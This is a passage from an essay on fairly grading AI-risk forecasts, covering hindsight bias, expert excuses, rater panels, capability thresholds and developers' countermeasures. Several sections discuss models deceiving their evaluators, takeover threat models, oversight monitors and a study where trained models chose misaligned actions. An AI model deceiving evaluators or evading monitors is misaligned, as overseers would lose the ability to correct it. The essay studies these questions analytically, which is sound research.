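The size of the justified shift depends on how unsure people are of their earlier opinion. Suppose someone's best estimate of that opinion is 60%, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and they assume the opinion was calibrated, whatever it was. Learning that the event happened justifies a rise equal to the variance divided by the estimate, 0.01 / 0.60, or about 1.7 points. A standard deviation of 20 points would justify a rise of 6.7 points. By the same formula, a standard deviation of about 15 points would justify the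 9.2-point rise in Fischhoff's second experiment, where the average starting point was 25%. Students who had never thought about the Gurkhas could be that unsure, so some of the measured bias may be sensible inference. Some may also be a by-product of learning. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* follows up a 2023 study in which hindsight bias was associated with better estimates of things people had not yet judged.

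Dorst doesn't claim that people shift by the right amount, and his argument doesn't apply when they know their earlier probability. If the author wrote down a number, any shift away from it is an error.

Applying Dorst's reasoning to a prediction made only in words would corrupt the score. Suppose a "could" seems to mean 50%. If the event happens, the resolver infers that a well-informed author probably meant 60%, and if it doesn't, 40%. The Brier score improves from 0.25 to 0.16 either way. The inference may be right about what the author privately believed, but the resolver should grade what the author committed to in advance.

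### Vague warnings and reasonable hedges

Hindsight bias can make a vague warning about AI risk look prescient after a failure. Someone who has just read about a model deceiving its operators can find plenty of older essays warning that this could happen. They may easily overlook that some of those authors gave the same warning about a dozen failures that have not occurred.

A reasonable hedge can look like evasion in hindsight. If an event happens after an author gave it a 30% chance, "I only gave it 30%" sounds like an excuse, even if the figure was well judged. Readers may be just as suspicious of conditions. If AGI arrives and behaves well, they may think that Ngo and colleagues added "without substantial effort to prevent it" to protect themselves, although the phrase was in their argument from the start.

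A resolver can check for both errors by imagining the opposite outcome and rereading the sentence. If the resolver would count Zador and LeCun's "unlikely" as a real forecast should they turn out to be right, it must also count as one, with the same 10–40% range, if they turn out to be wrong.

### How experts defend failed forecasts

Forecasters can soften a failure by arguing that they were almost right. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected conditional forecasts from specialists in world politics, on subjects such as the future of the Soviet Union, and returned to the specialists once the results were known. His 1998 paper, *Close-Call Counterfactuals and Belief-System Defenses*, contains two studies of how experts judge claims that history nearly went differently. Experts in one study tended to reject such claims when they threatened a favoured theory, while those in the other tended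 to accept them when they would rescue a failed forecast.

Experts who had expected the Soviet Communist Party to keep power could point out that the hardliners' coup in Moscow in August 1991 might have succeeded. But anyone who gives partial credit for near misses should also take some credit away from predictions that only narrowly came true, and the experts Tetlock studied mostly didn't.

In his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock compared how much experts changed their minds with how much they should have. Before the outcome, the experts stated how confident they were in their own view, and how probable the outcome was under that view and under a rival one. Suppose an expert is 80% sure of her view, and gives an outcome a 90% chance if she is right and 30% if the rival view is right. If the outcome doesn't occur, Bayes' rule cuts her confidence in her view to 36%. Experts whose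 forecasts failed generally changed their confidence much less than they should have, given their own estimates. Goldgeier and Tetlock (2001), in *Psychology and International Relations Theory*, write that even experts are often too slow to change their minds, especially where people can argue about causes indefinitely because nobody knows what would have happened under another policy. AI risk has the same difficulty, since nobody knows what would have happened over the past few years without the safety work.

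The book's fourth chapter, which the investment research site CXO Advisory summarises, catalogues the defences that experts used. Both sides of the AI debate could use all seven:

| Defence | Possible version from someone who warned | Possible version from a critic |
|---|---|---|
| The condition was never met | No system reached the capability I meant | I was writing about a different kind of system |
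| An outside shock intervened | A war held back AI development | Sabotage caused the failure |
| It almost happened | Staff contained a serious incident just in time | Staff very nearly prevented the failure |
| Only the timing was off | The failure is still coming | The safety problem will still be solved, only later |
| The subject is unpredictable | Nobody can forecast how governments react | Nobody can forecast breakthroughs |
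| It was the right mistake to make | Too much caution was safer than too little | False alarms would have cost more |
| An unlikely outcome happened to occur | I always allowed for a good ending | I wrote "unlikely", not "impossible" |

Some of these defences will be true in particular cases. In Goldgeier and Tetlock's example of the "right mistake", American officials were slow to believe in Gorbachev's reforms, but one can defend them because trusting a hostile power by mistake would have been far worse. That is a good reason for a cautious policy, but it doesn't make the forecast behind the policy any more accurate.

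Of the defences a forecaster can offer, the claim that the condition was never met matters most for AI risk predictions. When it is true, the resolver has to annul the prediction. It is also easy to apply too loosely when the condition depends on a term such as "superintelligence" or "substantial effort". Tetlock later tried adjusting scores to give credit for some defences, but that can't show whether a particular defence is true. The resolver should decide whether the condition held before considering whether the forecaster needs the excuse.

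### The Kurzweil panels

Using several resolvers shows how much a verdict depends on the resolver. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, organised two volunteer panels to grade predictions from Ray Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Kurzweil had already graded his own predictions for 2009, counting 127 of 147, or 86%, as correct or essentially correct. *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020) reports that the first panel found about half of the 2009 predictions right and half wrong. In *Call for volunteers assessing Kurzweil 2019*, Armstrong described Kurzweil's record as decent but "much worse than his own self-evaluation".

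Self-serving judgement need not explain the whole gap. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil*, the post with the first panel's results, pointed out that raters will sometimes misunderstand a badly expressed prediction. A misread prediction is much like a random one, and most random predictions are false, so misunderstandings will usually count against the predictor. Vague predictions also widen the gap, because charitable readers, presumably including Kurzweil himself, accept them as basically true and others do not.

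In *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, Armstrong divided the predictions into 105 statements for the second panel. Each volunteer received them in random order and graded them on a five-point scale from "True" to "False", with "Cannot Decide" in the middle. Armstrong asked the volunteers to judge the statements against the world of 2019, because they were working during the pandemic, when conditions had temporarily changed. Thirty-four people returned grades, 24 of them for all 105 statements. More than half of the predictions were judged strongly wrong.

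The raters often disagreed. On a scale of 1 to 5, the standard deviation is 0 if everyone gives the same grade and 2 if half the raters choose each extreme. The average standard deviation over the 105 statements was about 1. Some of the disagreement probably came from Kurzweil's wording. For example, he wrote that "the employee's own learning and skill acquisition" was a growing component of most employment and complicated an issue about responsibility. A reader of the same instructions had to ask what he meant.

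With 34 independent raters and a standard deviation of 1, the average grade has a standard error of about 0.17 points, whereas a lone resolver could easily be a full point from the panel's average. But averaging doesn't remove a bias that all the raters share, and Armstrong recruited his volunteers through a single website, LessWrong.

### Setting the rules and choosing the resolvers

A resolver should write the criteria before gathering evidence. For each claim, the resolver should specify what would show that the condition held, what would show that the outcome occurred, and which sources will settle each point. Publishing a dated copy makes later changes visible. Someone who grades a 2022 essay in 2026 will already know some of what happened. Quoting the relevant passage beside each criterion partly addresses this, because other people can then check whether the criterion came from the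 essay or from recent news.

Different people should then judge the condition and the outcome. For the claim that models will deceive their evaluators unless developers adopt specific precautions, one group examines what precautions developers took, and another whether models deceived their evaluators. Neither group sees the other's evidence or verdict until both have finished. Otherwise, people who know that deception occurred will tend to find the precautions inadequate, much as Kamin and Rachlinski's subjects did after the flood. The separation can't be perfect, since resolvers follow the news, and it would be useless for an outcome as conspicuous as an AI takeover. It is more practical for technical outcomes that few people outside the field have followed.

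Both groups should include people who take the risk of an AI takeover seriously and people who don't, and they should apply the same standards to warnings and to criticism. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) offers some precedent, since it analyses both the hopes of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where AI research began, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's criticism of the field. A mixed panel will still contain biased people, but publishing the votes by camp shows where their loyalties may have decided a verdict. If both camps independently reach the same answer, readers on either side have more reason to accept it.

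The resolvers should record their verdicts before discussing them, so that someone can measure how well they agree. A simple percentage can be misleading. Suppose two resolvers grade 20 claims, each marks 16 as false and 4 as true, and they agree on 16 of the 20. Their agreement is 80%, but if they had assigned the same numbers of verdicts at random, they would have agreed 68% of the time on average (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A common statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

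κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. When kappa is low, the criteria are probably too vague. Rewriting the criteria and starting again with new resolvers is safer than asking the original resolvers to talk until they agree, because the more confident people may get their way.

Each verdict should come with an advance statement of what evidence would flip it, as the verdict on open models did in the *Situational Awareness* scorecard. If the author is alive, the resolver can ask them whether the criteria are fair and whether the condition already holds, before anyone collects evidence about the outcome. An author who has agreed that the condition holds will find it much harder to argue later that it never did.

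### Language models as resolvers

Language models could do much of this work cheaply. A model can apply written criteria to thousands of claims, and the resolver can run it again with the claims in a different order or the authors' names removed. Repeated runs are useful because the answers vary from run to run, as they did when Spicer asked GPT-4o to extract predictions from a single article.

The main problem is leakage, in which information from after the forecast reaches a model that is supposed to judge without it. In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) tested models on economic and financial data from before their training ended. The models could recall the exact values of some indicators. Even when told to use only what was known at an earlier date, they "forecast" as accurately as if they were recalling the values. Instructions to ignore the outcome also failed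 in Fischhoff's second experiment. Hiding names gave little protection because the models were good at identifying the subject from small clues. Removing the author's name from a famous essay would probably fail for the same reason. Newer models are more capable, but they have also been trained on more text about the years in question.

Web searches can also leak the outcome. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) warns that limiting a search to pages before a certain date is unreliable, partly because people edit pages after their listed date. The paper also describes a leak that comes from choosing only questions that have already resolved. If a question asks whether something will happen before 2040 and it has already resolved, the answer must be yes, because it can't resolve to no until 2040. The problem is worse for undated AI warnings,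 because they can come true but never expire. A list of the resolved ones will therefore make the people who issued them look more accurate than they are.

Models also have an advantage over people, because a model trained only on text from before an outcome cannot be influenced by it. In 2028, a resolver could give *Situational Awareness* to an archived model trained on text up to mid-2024 and ask what probability the text's hedges convey. For older texts, a resolver could use models like those in *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025), each trained only on text available up to a particular date. Those models are small, however, and might not interpret a long argument well enough to be useful.

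Current models are better suited to judging outcomes, where recent knowledge helps. But agreement between models is weaker evidence than agreement between people who reached their views separately. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models and found that, on one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The errors of larger and more accurate models were highly correlated even when different companies had built the models. Some predictions are also about the conduct of the companies that make the leading models, which creates a conflict of interest. A person should check any verdict on whether those companies took adequate precautions.

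A resolver can test a model for hindsight bias by repeating Fischhoff's design. The resolver gives the model the same passage in three separate sessions, once with no outcome, once with a report that the event happened, and once with a report that it did not. If the probability the model assigns to the author's hedge changes with the report, the reported outcome is biasing its interpretation, and the resolver should use the figure from the session with no outcome. The test works only if the model has no other information about what happened, which is another reason to keep old models available.

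## Deciding whether the capability level was reached

Many AI risk predictions apply only once systems are "human-level", "superintelligent" or able to do research on their own. Before looking for the predicted failure, a resolver has to turn that condition into a test, such as a benchmark score, the length of task a model can complete, a demonstrated achievement or a panel's verdict. In late 2026 these tests give conflicting results for the same generation of systems, because the systems are far better at some things than others.

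### Benchmark scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of marking them, so anyone can check whether a model has passed a stated score. RE-Bench, for example, has seven open-ended machine learning problems. A score of 0 matches the starting code given to each model, and a score of 1 matches a baseline set by human experts. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, analysed a survey in which 421 people forecast the best benchmark scores of 2025. The median forecast for RE-Bench was 1.1, and the actual best score was 1.13, up from 0.61 a year earlier.

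Epoch AI warns against taking the RE-Bench score of 1.13 as proof that AI has crossed a threshold such as "better than human experts at AI research". The RE-Bench tasks are "clean", with quick feedback and little happening in parallel, while real AI research involves millions of lines of code. The score also covers only five of the seven problems. More generally, benchmarks leave out any part of the work that their designers couldn't turn into a scored task, and companies sometimes tune their models to the best-known benchmarks.

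### The length of task a model can complete

METR, a non-profit research group, introduced a measure with more intuitive units, the 50% time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Its researchers timed skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and had AI models attempt the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

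Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give METR's original formula for the probability *p* that a model completes a task that takes people a time *t*:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*

A higher α means a more capable model, and a higher β means that its success rate falls faster as tasks get longer. At *p* = 50% the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β). At 80% the left side is 1.39, so the horizon is 2^(−1.39/β) times the 50% horizon. If β were 0.7, for example, the 80% horizon would be about a quarter of the 50% horizon. A threshold in hours therefore needs a stated success rate too.

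The best public models had a 50% horizon of about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. It estimated that horizons double about every 3.6 months.

The trend in time horizons is more certain than their level. When METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, recent models' horizons fell by up to 20%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human completion times. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could become anything from 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

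The same proportional increase in task length does not mean the same increase in difficulty, either. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take humans about 30 minutes are only slightly harder for AI than tasks that take about 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete, not how long the model can work alone. So an 8-hour horizon would not settle Julian Schrittwieser's 2025 prediction that models would "autonomously work for full days" by mid-2026. The people METR timed were also new to each project, and an experienced employee might need much less than eight hours for an "8-hour" task. Most jobs also lack the clear instructions and automatic marking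 of METR's tasks, and METR found that models do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises the common practice of using horizons on software tasks to predict the replacement of knowledge workers.

### Demonstrated achievements

A forecaster can name a real achievement instead of relying on test exercises. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's "o-series" models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. These are seven famous mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize. *2025 in AI predictions*, a review of forecasts that had come due, marks the forecast false. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the problem about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*, about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours.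 McLau's forecast still gets a Brier score of 0.36, because the deadline was part of the claim. But if a warning had described what happens once AI can solve such problems, its condition would have been met a little over eight months after McLau's deadline.

An achievement clearly shows that a system succeeded once, with whatever resources its developer chose to spend, but it is little evidence of reliability or of other abilities. It can also be unclear how much people contributed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, while OpenAI denies having seen that work. The dispute would matter to a resolver if the threshold were mathematical discovery without human help.

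### Panel verdicts

A panel can weigh evidence that no single measure captures. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), outside researchers examined internal evidence on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Their main finding, as summarised in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that research done by AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration.

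Readers have to take much of this on trust because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers can also disagree about what a verdict implies. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, took the report as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then accelerate all the way to superintelligence.

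A developer's verdict on its own systems needs more care. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had met its goal of building an "automated research intern" by that month. OpenAI defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), the company reported two months later that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. Both statements can be true, because "can carry out" doesn't specify a success rate. A resolver who required 80% reliability would have said the goal had not been met.

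A developer may also stop using the scale. The survey that Epoch AI analysed asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for AI persuasion from medium to high. OpenAI removed persuasion from its risk framework in April 2025, so the question never got an answer.

### Uneven capability

In 2024 Elon Musk predicted that "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year". *2025 in AI predictions* grades this "mostly false", but adds that jagged capabilities make it difficult to evaluate. Capabilities are jagged when a system is far above human level at one task and below it at a similar one. If "smarter" means better at some task, the prediction was already true, since computers have beaten the best human chess players for decades. If it means better at every task, a single weakness makes the prediction false. Musk presumably meant something in between, but he didn't say which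 abilities counted.

Performance varies even within one kind of work. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% success rate therefore didn't mean an even chance of success on every task. Similarly, OpenAI's agents scored 79% on checking training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for running trained models.

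The gap is wider between tasks that a computer can mark and tasks that need judgement. The Navier–Stokes result came in September. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in November METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They were improving, however, and on the design task recent models such as Opus 5.5 had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year.

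Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure the gap. At 80% reliability, the task lengths estimated on METR's scale were 33 times as long as the research tasks that comparable models could complete inside OpenAI, and 41 times as long as those at Google. Naam inferred the METR-scale estimates from a general index of benchmark scores, and acknowledges that the index is open to objections and that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible. The exact ratio is therefore doubtful, but measurement error in METR's horizons is much too small to explain a 33-fold gap.

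A more basic difficulty is that AI capability has no natural unit. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no available measure works like a thermometer, on which each degree represents the same increase in heat. A threshold test doesn't need such a unit, because it only checks whether a system is above or below a line. But a resolver can draw that line for only one ability at a time, and a general word like "smarter" doesn't specify how to combine the results.

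### How the meaning of AGI moves

The resolver's problem gets worse when people change what they mean by a threshold. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Cotra described a panel at a DealBook conference in New York. The moderator asked whether AGI, defined as AI that "can do everything humans can do", was more likely than not by 2030. Seven or eight of the ten or so panellists raised their hands. Cotra did not, because she expected it to take longer. A few questions later, eight of the panellists predicted that AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the next ten years.

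Cotra asked how both could be true. Some of the panellists then said that "we kind of already have AGI". Within minutes, they had replaced the moderator's definition, which they had accepted and no system had met, with one that they thought existing systems had met. They also complained that other people kept moving the goalposts, meaning that critics raise the standard whenever a system meets it, although the panellists themselves had just lowered it.

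*2025 in AI predictions* calls AGI a less and less useful term, and the definitions that it quotes show why. Here is how four of them stand in early December 2026:

| Who set the test | What would count | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Victor Taelin | Proving theorems in a proof assistant as competently as Taelin | Reached, judging by the year's computer-checked proofs |
| Demis Hassabis | Inventing new scientific hypotheses or conjectures, not only proving existing ones | Not shown by those proofs, which settled existing questions |
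| Andrew Critch | Replacing people, at lower cost, in most jobs, weighted by the power that each job carries | Not shown, since time horizons don't measure whole jobs |
| David Patterson | Doing all jobs | Not reached |

A resolver who substitutes a weaker definition than the author's will judge a prediction too early. Someone who thinks that AGI arrived with an early chatbot, for example, could decide it was time to score the warning by Ngo and colleagues, see no disaster and mark it wrong. Cotra describes a similar effect on opinion, in which people who believe they already have AGI see little change and conclude that AGI doesn't matter much. Substituting a stronger definition delays the verdict, perhaps forever. As with other ambiguous wording, the resolver should keep to what the author meant at the time and treat any later definition as a new prediction.

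### When the outcome is absent below the threshold

If a prediction says that a failure will appear at a certain capability level, the failure's absence below that level doesn't make the prediction false. El Louadi (2025) may overlook this in *Humanity in the Age of AI*. The paper, dated 30 November 2025, compares *AI 2027* and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with evidence from the previous three years. El Louadi found no sustained self-improvement by AI systems, no independent strategic awareness and no uncontrollable, lethal misalignment. He argued that their continued absence should make people more sceptical of a near-term catastrophe.

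Whether humanity's survival counts as evidence about a prediction depends on what the prediction claims. Yudkowsky and Soares predict what will happen if someone builds a superintelligence. Nobody had built one by November 2025, so people who accepted their thesis and people who rejected it both expected humanity to still be alive. The likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation under one view divided by its probability under a rival view, was therefore 1, and survival didn't support either view over the other.

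Claims about timing are different because the absence of an expected development is some evidence against them, though it may be weak. Suppose one forecaster gave a 10% chance that AI would begin improving itself at an accelerating rate by the end of 2025, and another gave 1%. The first then gave a 90% chance that this would not happen and the second gave 99%, so its absence favours the second by a likelihood ratio of only 1.1.

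El Louadi anticipated the reply that AI had not reached the critical level. He rejected it, arguing that performance had improved smoothly as computing power grew, with no inflection point. This is a better argument than the absence of catastrophe, since a smooth trend could be some evidence against a sudden jump. But he calculated the "observed" line on his chart by applying a known scaling law to the growth in computing power, so it would have been smooth however the models actually performed. A second chart shows annual gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, falling from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while research spending rose nearly fivefold, but gains on any exam have to shrink as scores approach 100%.

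The inflection point has since appeared. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed figures that OpenAI published for 13 models. Pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. The acceleration began in February 2026, less than three months after the date on El Louadi's paper. He had conceded that his data couldn't rule out a future acceleration.

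El Louadi's observation that people were responsible for every major advance is now only partly right, given METR's finding about AI research at Anthropic. But OpenAI reported in September that people still set its research priorities and decided which ideas to pursue, so AI systems have not yet been shown to improve themselves without human direction. There has also been no AI takeover, though this still isn't evidence about what a superintelligence would do. El Louadi had a reasonable case in 2025 for doubting short timelines, but he was wrong to use much the same evidence against claims about what would happen after the threshold.

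### When "not yet" stops being an answer

The opposite mistake is to keep concluding that the capability level hasn't been reached, so that the prediction is never tested. An author who never defines superintelligence can say that each new system isn't the kind they meant. Critics can do this too. Someone who demands a system "smarter than a house cat" before taking the risk seriously could dismiss one that proves great theorems because it can't find its way around a kitchen. Whether claims about superintelligence are falsifiable at all is a separate question, but a resolver can at least avoid answering "not yet" automatically.

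The resolver should first name the capability threshold that the argument requires. Cotra's 2022 essay requires at least two. To deceive its evaluators, a model must understand how they judge it and plan around them. To seize control, it must also be able to overcome human resistance, which is much harder. Models could cross the first threshold years before the second. Once they do, the resolver should test the deception prediction, even if the models are weak at an unrelated task such as laboratory work.

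The choice of which ability to measure can greatly affect the result. If a warning depends on a model making plans that its overseers can't read, the relevant ability is reasoning without writing down the steps. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures this ability ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the written reasoning). Models such as GPT-5.5 had a 50% horizon of roughly three minutes, and this horizon had doubled about once a year since 2019. A resolver who used METR's figure of 27 hours instead could declare the warning due many years too soon.

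Once the ability is clear, the resolver should record a range of dates for when AI reached the required level. The range starts when a careful reader could first say that AI had reached it, and ends when almost any careful reader would agree. For OpenAI's research intern, the range started in September 2026 and had not ended in November for anyone who required high reliability. The resolver should start counting the absence of the predicted failure against the prediction only after the range ends.

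Measurement error adds little to the range. An error by a factor of 2.3 equals log₂ 2.3, or about 1.2 doublings, which moves the crossing date by about four months either way at 3.6 months per doubling. Judging by the AGI table, disagreement over definitions can move the date by years, so the resolver should spend more effort on the wording than on refining the measurements.

Finally, the resolver should set a capability level after which a warning's author can no longer say that the condition is unmet. In her interview, Cotra used a strict standard that she credits to Ryan Greenblatt, "top-human-expert-dominating AI", which is better than the best human expert at every task that people can do remotely from a computer. This would be a sensible limit for warnings about "human-level" AI, but too low for warnings about superintelligence, where the limit might be a system that outperforms whole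 organisations of experts at the same tasks.

Any such limit is a judgement call, so the resolver should publish it and, if possible, get the author's agreement before any system comes close to it. If the author won't accept any limit, the resolver should record the claim as too vague to resolve rather than as "not yet due". A critic who says that advanced AI will remain under control should also have to name a limit, because otherwise the critic could dismiss any failure by saying that the system involved was not the kind they meant.

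When a resolver answers "not yet" below the limit, they should state which ability is still missing and when they will check again. A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows about tenfold in a year, so the resolver should check at least once a year.

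## Deciding whether specific countermeasures were absent

A prediction about what will happen without a specific countermeasure can become untestable if developers heed it, because they may adopt the countermeasure. This is less of a problem for predictions that depend on a capability threshold, since developers pursue new capabilities for their own reasons and usually reach the threshold whether or not anyone believes the warning.

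In the *Appendices* to her essay, Cotra wrote that if humanity avoids a takeover, it will be because people became worried enough about the basic training method to switch to a strategy designed to reduce the risk. She would be wrong if companies never made such a switch and very powerful models stayed under control anyway, and she could not then credit the warning with preventing a takeover.

Suppose a writer puts the chance of a failure at 60% without a certain precaution and 5% with it, while a critic puts it at 2% either way. If developers skip the precaution and the failure doesn't occur, the likelihood ratio is 0.98 / 0.40, or about 2.5 in the critic's favour. If they take the precaution and the failure doesn't occur, the ratio is 0.98 / 0.95, or about 1.03, which is almost no evidence against the writer.

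A warning might also help cause what it predicts, because language models learn from text that includes such warnings. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on different mixtures of text. They then had the models choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in a range of scenarios, some inspired by *AI 2027*. Models trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Filtering out most writing about AI cut this rate to 31%. Adding synthetic documents about misbehaving AIs raised it to 51%, while adding documents about well-behaved AIs cut it to 9%.

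The rise to 51% is weak evidence that warnings do harm. It disappeared on a second set of questions, for which the team had written no documents, and it reversed after the models were trained further. Each question had only two options, so 45% and 51% are both close to the 50% that random answers would give. Filtering helped on both sets of questions, but the filter removed science fiction about evil robots along with serious warnings. A resolver has little reason yet to discount a prediction because it may have fulfilled itself.

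### Which measures count as ordinary practice

Before asking whether developers took specific countermeasures, the resolver has to decide which measures are ordinary. Cotra's naive-safety assumption allows companies to take basic and obvious precautions, and she listed six that she considered baseline:

- using more careful and better-informed people to rate the model
- giving the model instructions that ask for better behaviour
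- requiring it to justify its actions
- training it in more varied situations
- tempting it to misbehave in artificial situations and penalising it if it does
- correcting its rewards after discovering bad behaviour.

She expected these measures to fix everyday problems, such as prejudiced speech, without removing the model's incentive to deceive its evaluators. A second list has seven measures that might help more:

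- finding a training process that developers have strong reason to think is safe even for very powerful models
- training only models too weak to take control, and using their advice to make stronger ones safe
- tempting models with apparent chances to take over, and selecting against those that accept
- understanding models' internal workings well enough to select for good motives
- training evaluators to resist manipulation and to reward honest procedures over good results
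- improving security so that models can't tamper with their rewards
- setting several different models to check one another.

Some techniques appear on both lists in different forms. The baseline list includes tempting a model to cheat in a game and using careful evaluators. The specific list includes tempting a model to seize power and training evaluators against manipulation. Cotra concedes in the main essay that the boundary is also fuzzy for advanced oversight methods. She notes that one could call WebGPT, an early model that answered questions by searching the web, a simple version of them.

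Ordinary practice has also changed since 2022. Cotra defined the baseline by its resemblance to techniques already in regular use, so the resolver should base it on the techniques in regular use when the essay was published. Otherwise, every successful countermeasure would count as ordinary once enough companies adopted it, and a critic could say that ordinary engineering had been enough, even if companies adopted the measure because of the warning.

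A strict baseline contains only the measures Cotra counted as baseline in 2022, while a loose one also includes newer measures that work the same way, by judging and rewarding behaviour that people can see. The choice affects how to classify several things that laboratories have done since.

Some companies now train models on written principles. According to Jose and Stastny's *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), Anthropic uses a published constitution to train its Claude models. The document is much longer than the instructions Cotra had in mind, and it tells Claude not to undermine appropriate human oversight. But Cotra's objection to instructions still applies. She argued that a capable model asked to be wise and ethical would learn to act the way its evaluators imagine a wise and ethical person would.

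Companies also test models for dangerous capabilities, as OpenAI does for its risk ratings. A test by itself doesn't make a model safer. But Cotra's second list includes a policy of building only models that people can control, and a test becomes part of such a policy if a bad result would stop the company from training or releasing the model.

Monitors that read a model's internal activity are the clearest departure from the baseline. Anthropic said in December 2026 that it was running such monitors in production, but that they were not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence.

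| Measure | Under a strict baseline | Under a loose baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Training on written principles | Specific | Ordinary |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Specific | Ordinary, unless a bad result stops training or release |
| Tests for deception and sabotage | Ordinary | Ordinary |
| Monitors based on model internals | Specific | Specific, but only partly in place |

Under the strict baseline, the naive-safety assumption had failed by late 2026, because companies had gone well beyond the 2022 measures. Under the loose one it mostly held, with the monitors as the main exception. (It is only one of Cotra's three assumptions, so neither answer settles her prediction.)

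The loose baseline fits her argument better. She thought that rewarding good behaviour changes what a model must do to earn reward but gives it no reason to be honest when it could get away with lying. That reasoning applies as much to a technique from 2026 as to one from 2022. But it doesn't fully match her lists, because training evaluators against manipulation also works by rewarding visible behaviour, so the resolver should publish both verdicts and say which one fits her reasoning better.

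Vaguer conditions, such as the "substantial effort" of Ngo and colleagues, don't list countermeasures to check. The resolver should judge whether such a condition was met by what developers did, such as the staff they assigned or the releases they delayed, and never by whether the failure occurred.

The answer can also differ between companies and change over time. AFP's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) covers a ranking that placed Anthropic highest but found the industry failing to combat "existential" threats. Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) covers a third-party review that found leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols. The record should therefore show which company took each measure, when it started and when it stopped. For a warning about takeover, the relevant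 measures are those of the company whose model reached the dangerous capability, since caution at other companies may not make that model safe.

### Rescoring a forecast with what actually happened

If the condition failed, the resolver can still check whether the author's reasoning gives the right answer under the conditions that actually occurred. Climate scientists have done this with old projections of global warming, which depend on how much greenhouse gas people later emit. A model can describe the atmosphere correctly and still predict the wrong temperature because its authors misjudged future emissions.

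*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) checked 17 projections published from 1970 to 2001 against observations up to 2017. It first compared the projected temperature rise with the actual rise, and judged a projection consistent if the 95% confidence interval for the difference included zero. Ten projections were consistent, four projected too much warming, and three projected too little.

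They then adjusted for radiative forcing, which is the change in the Earth's energy balance that greenhouse gases and other influences cause, in watts per square metre. For each projection and for the observations, they calculated how much warming went with a given increase in human-caused forcing:

Implied response = 3.7 × (change in temperature / change in forcing)

The 3.7 is the forcing from doubling carbon dioxide, so the result is the warming that a doubling would imply. If a projection assumed too much forcing and therefore predicted too much warming, the two errors largely cancel in the ratio. After this adjustment, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations.

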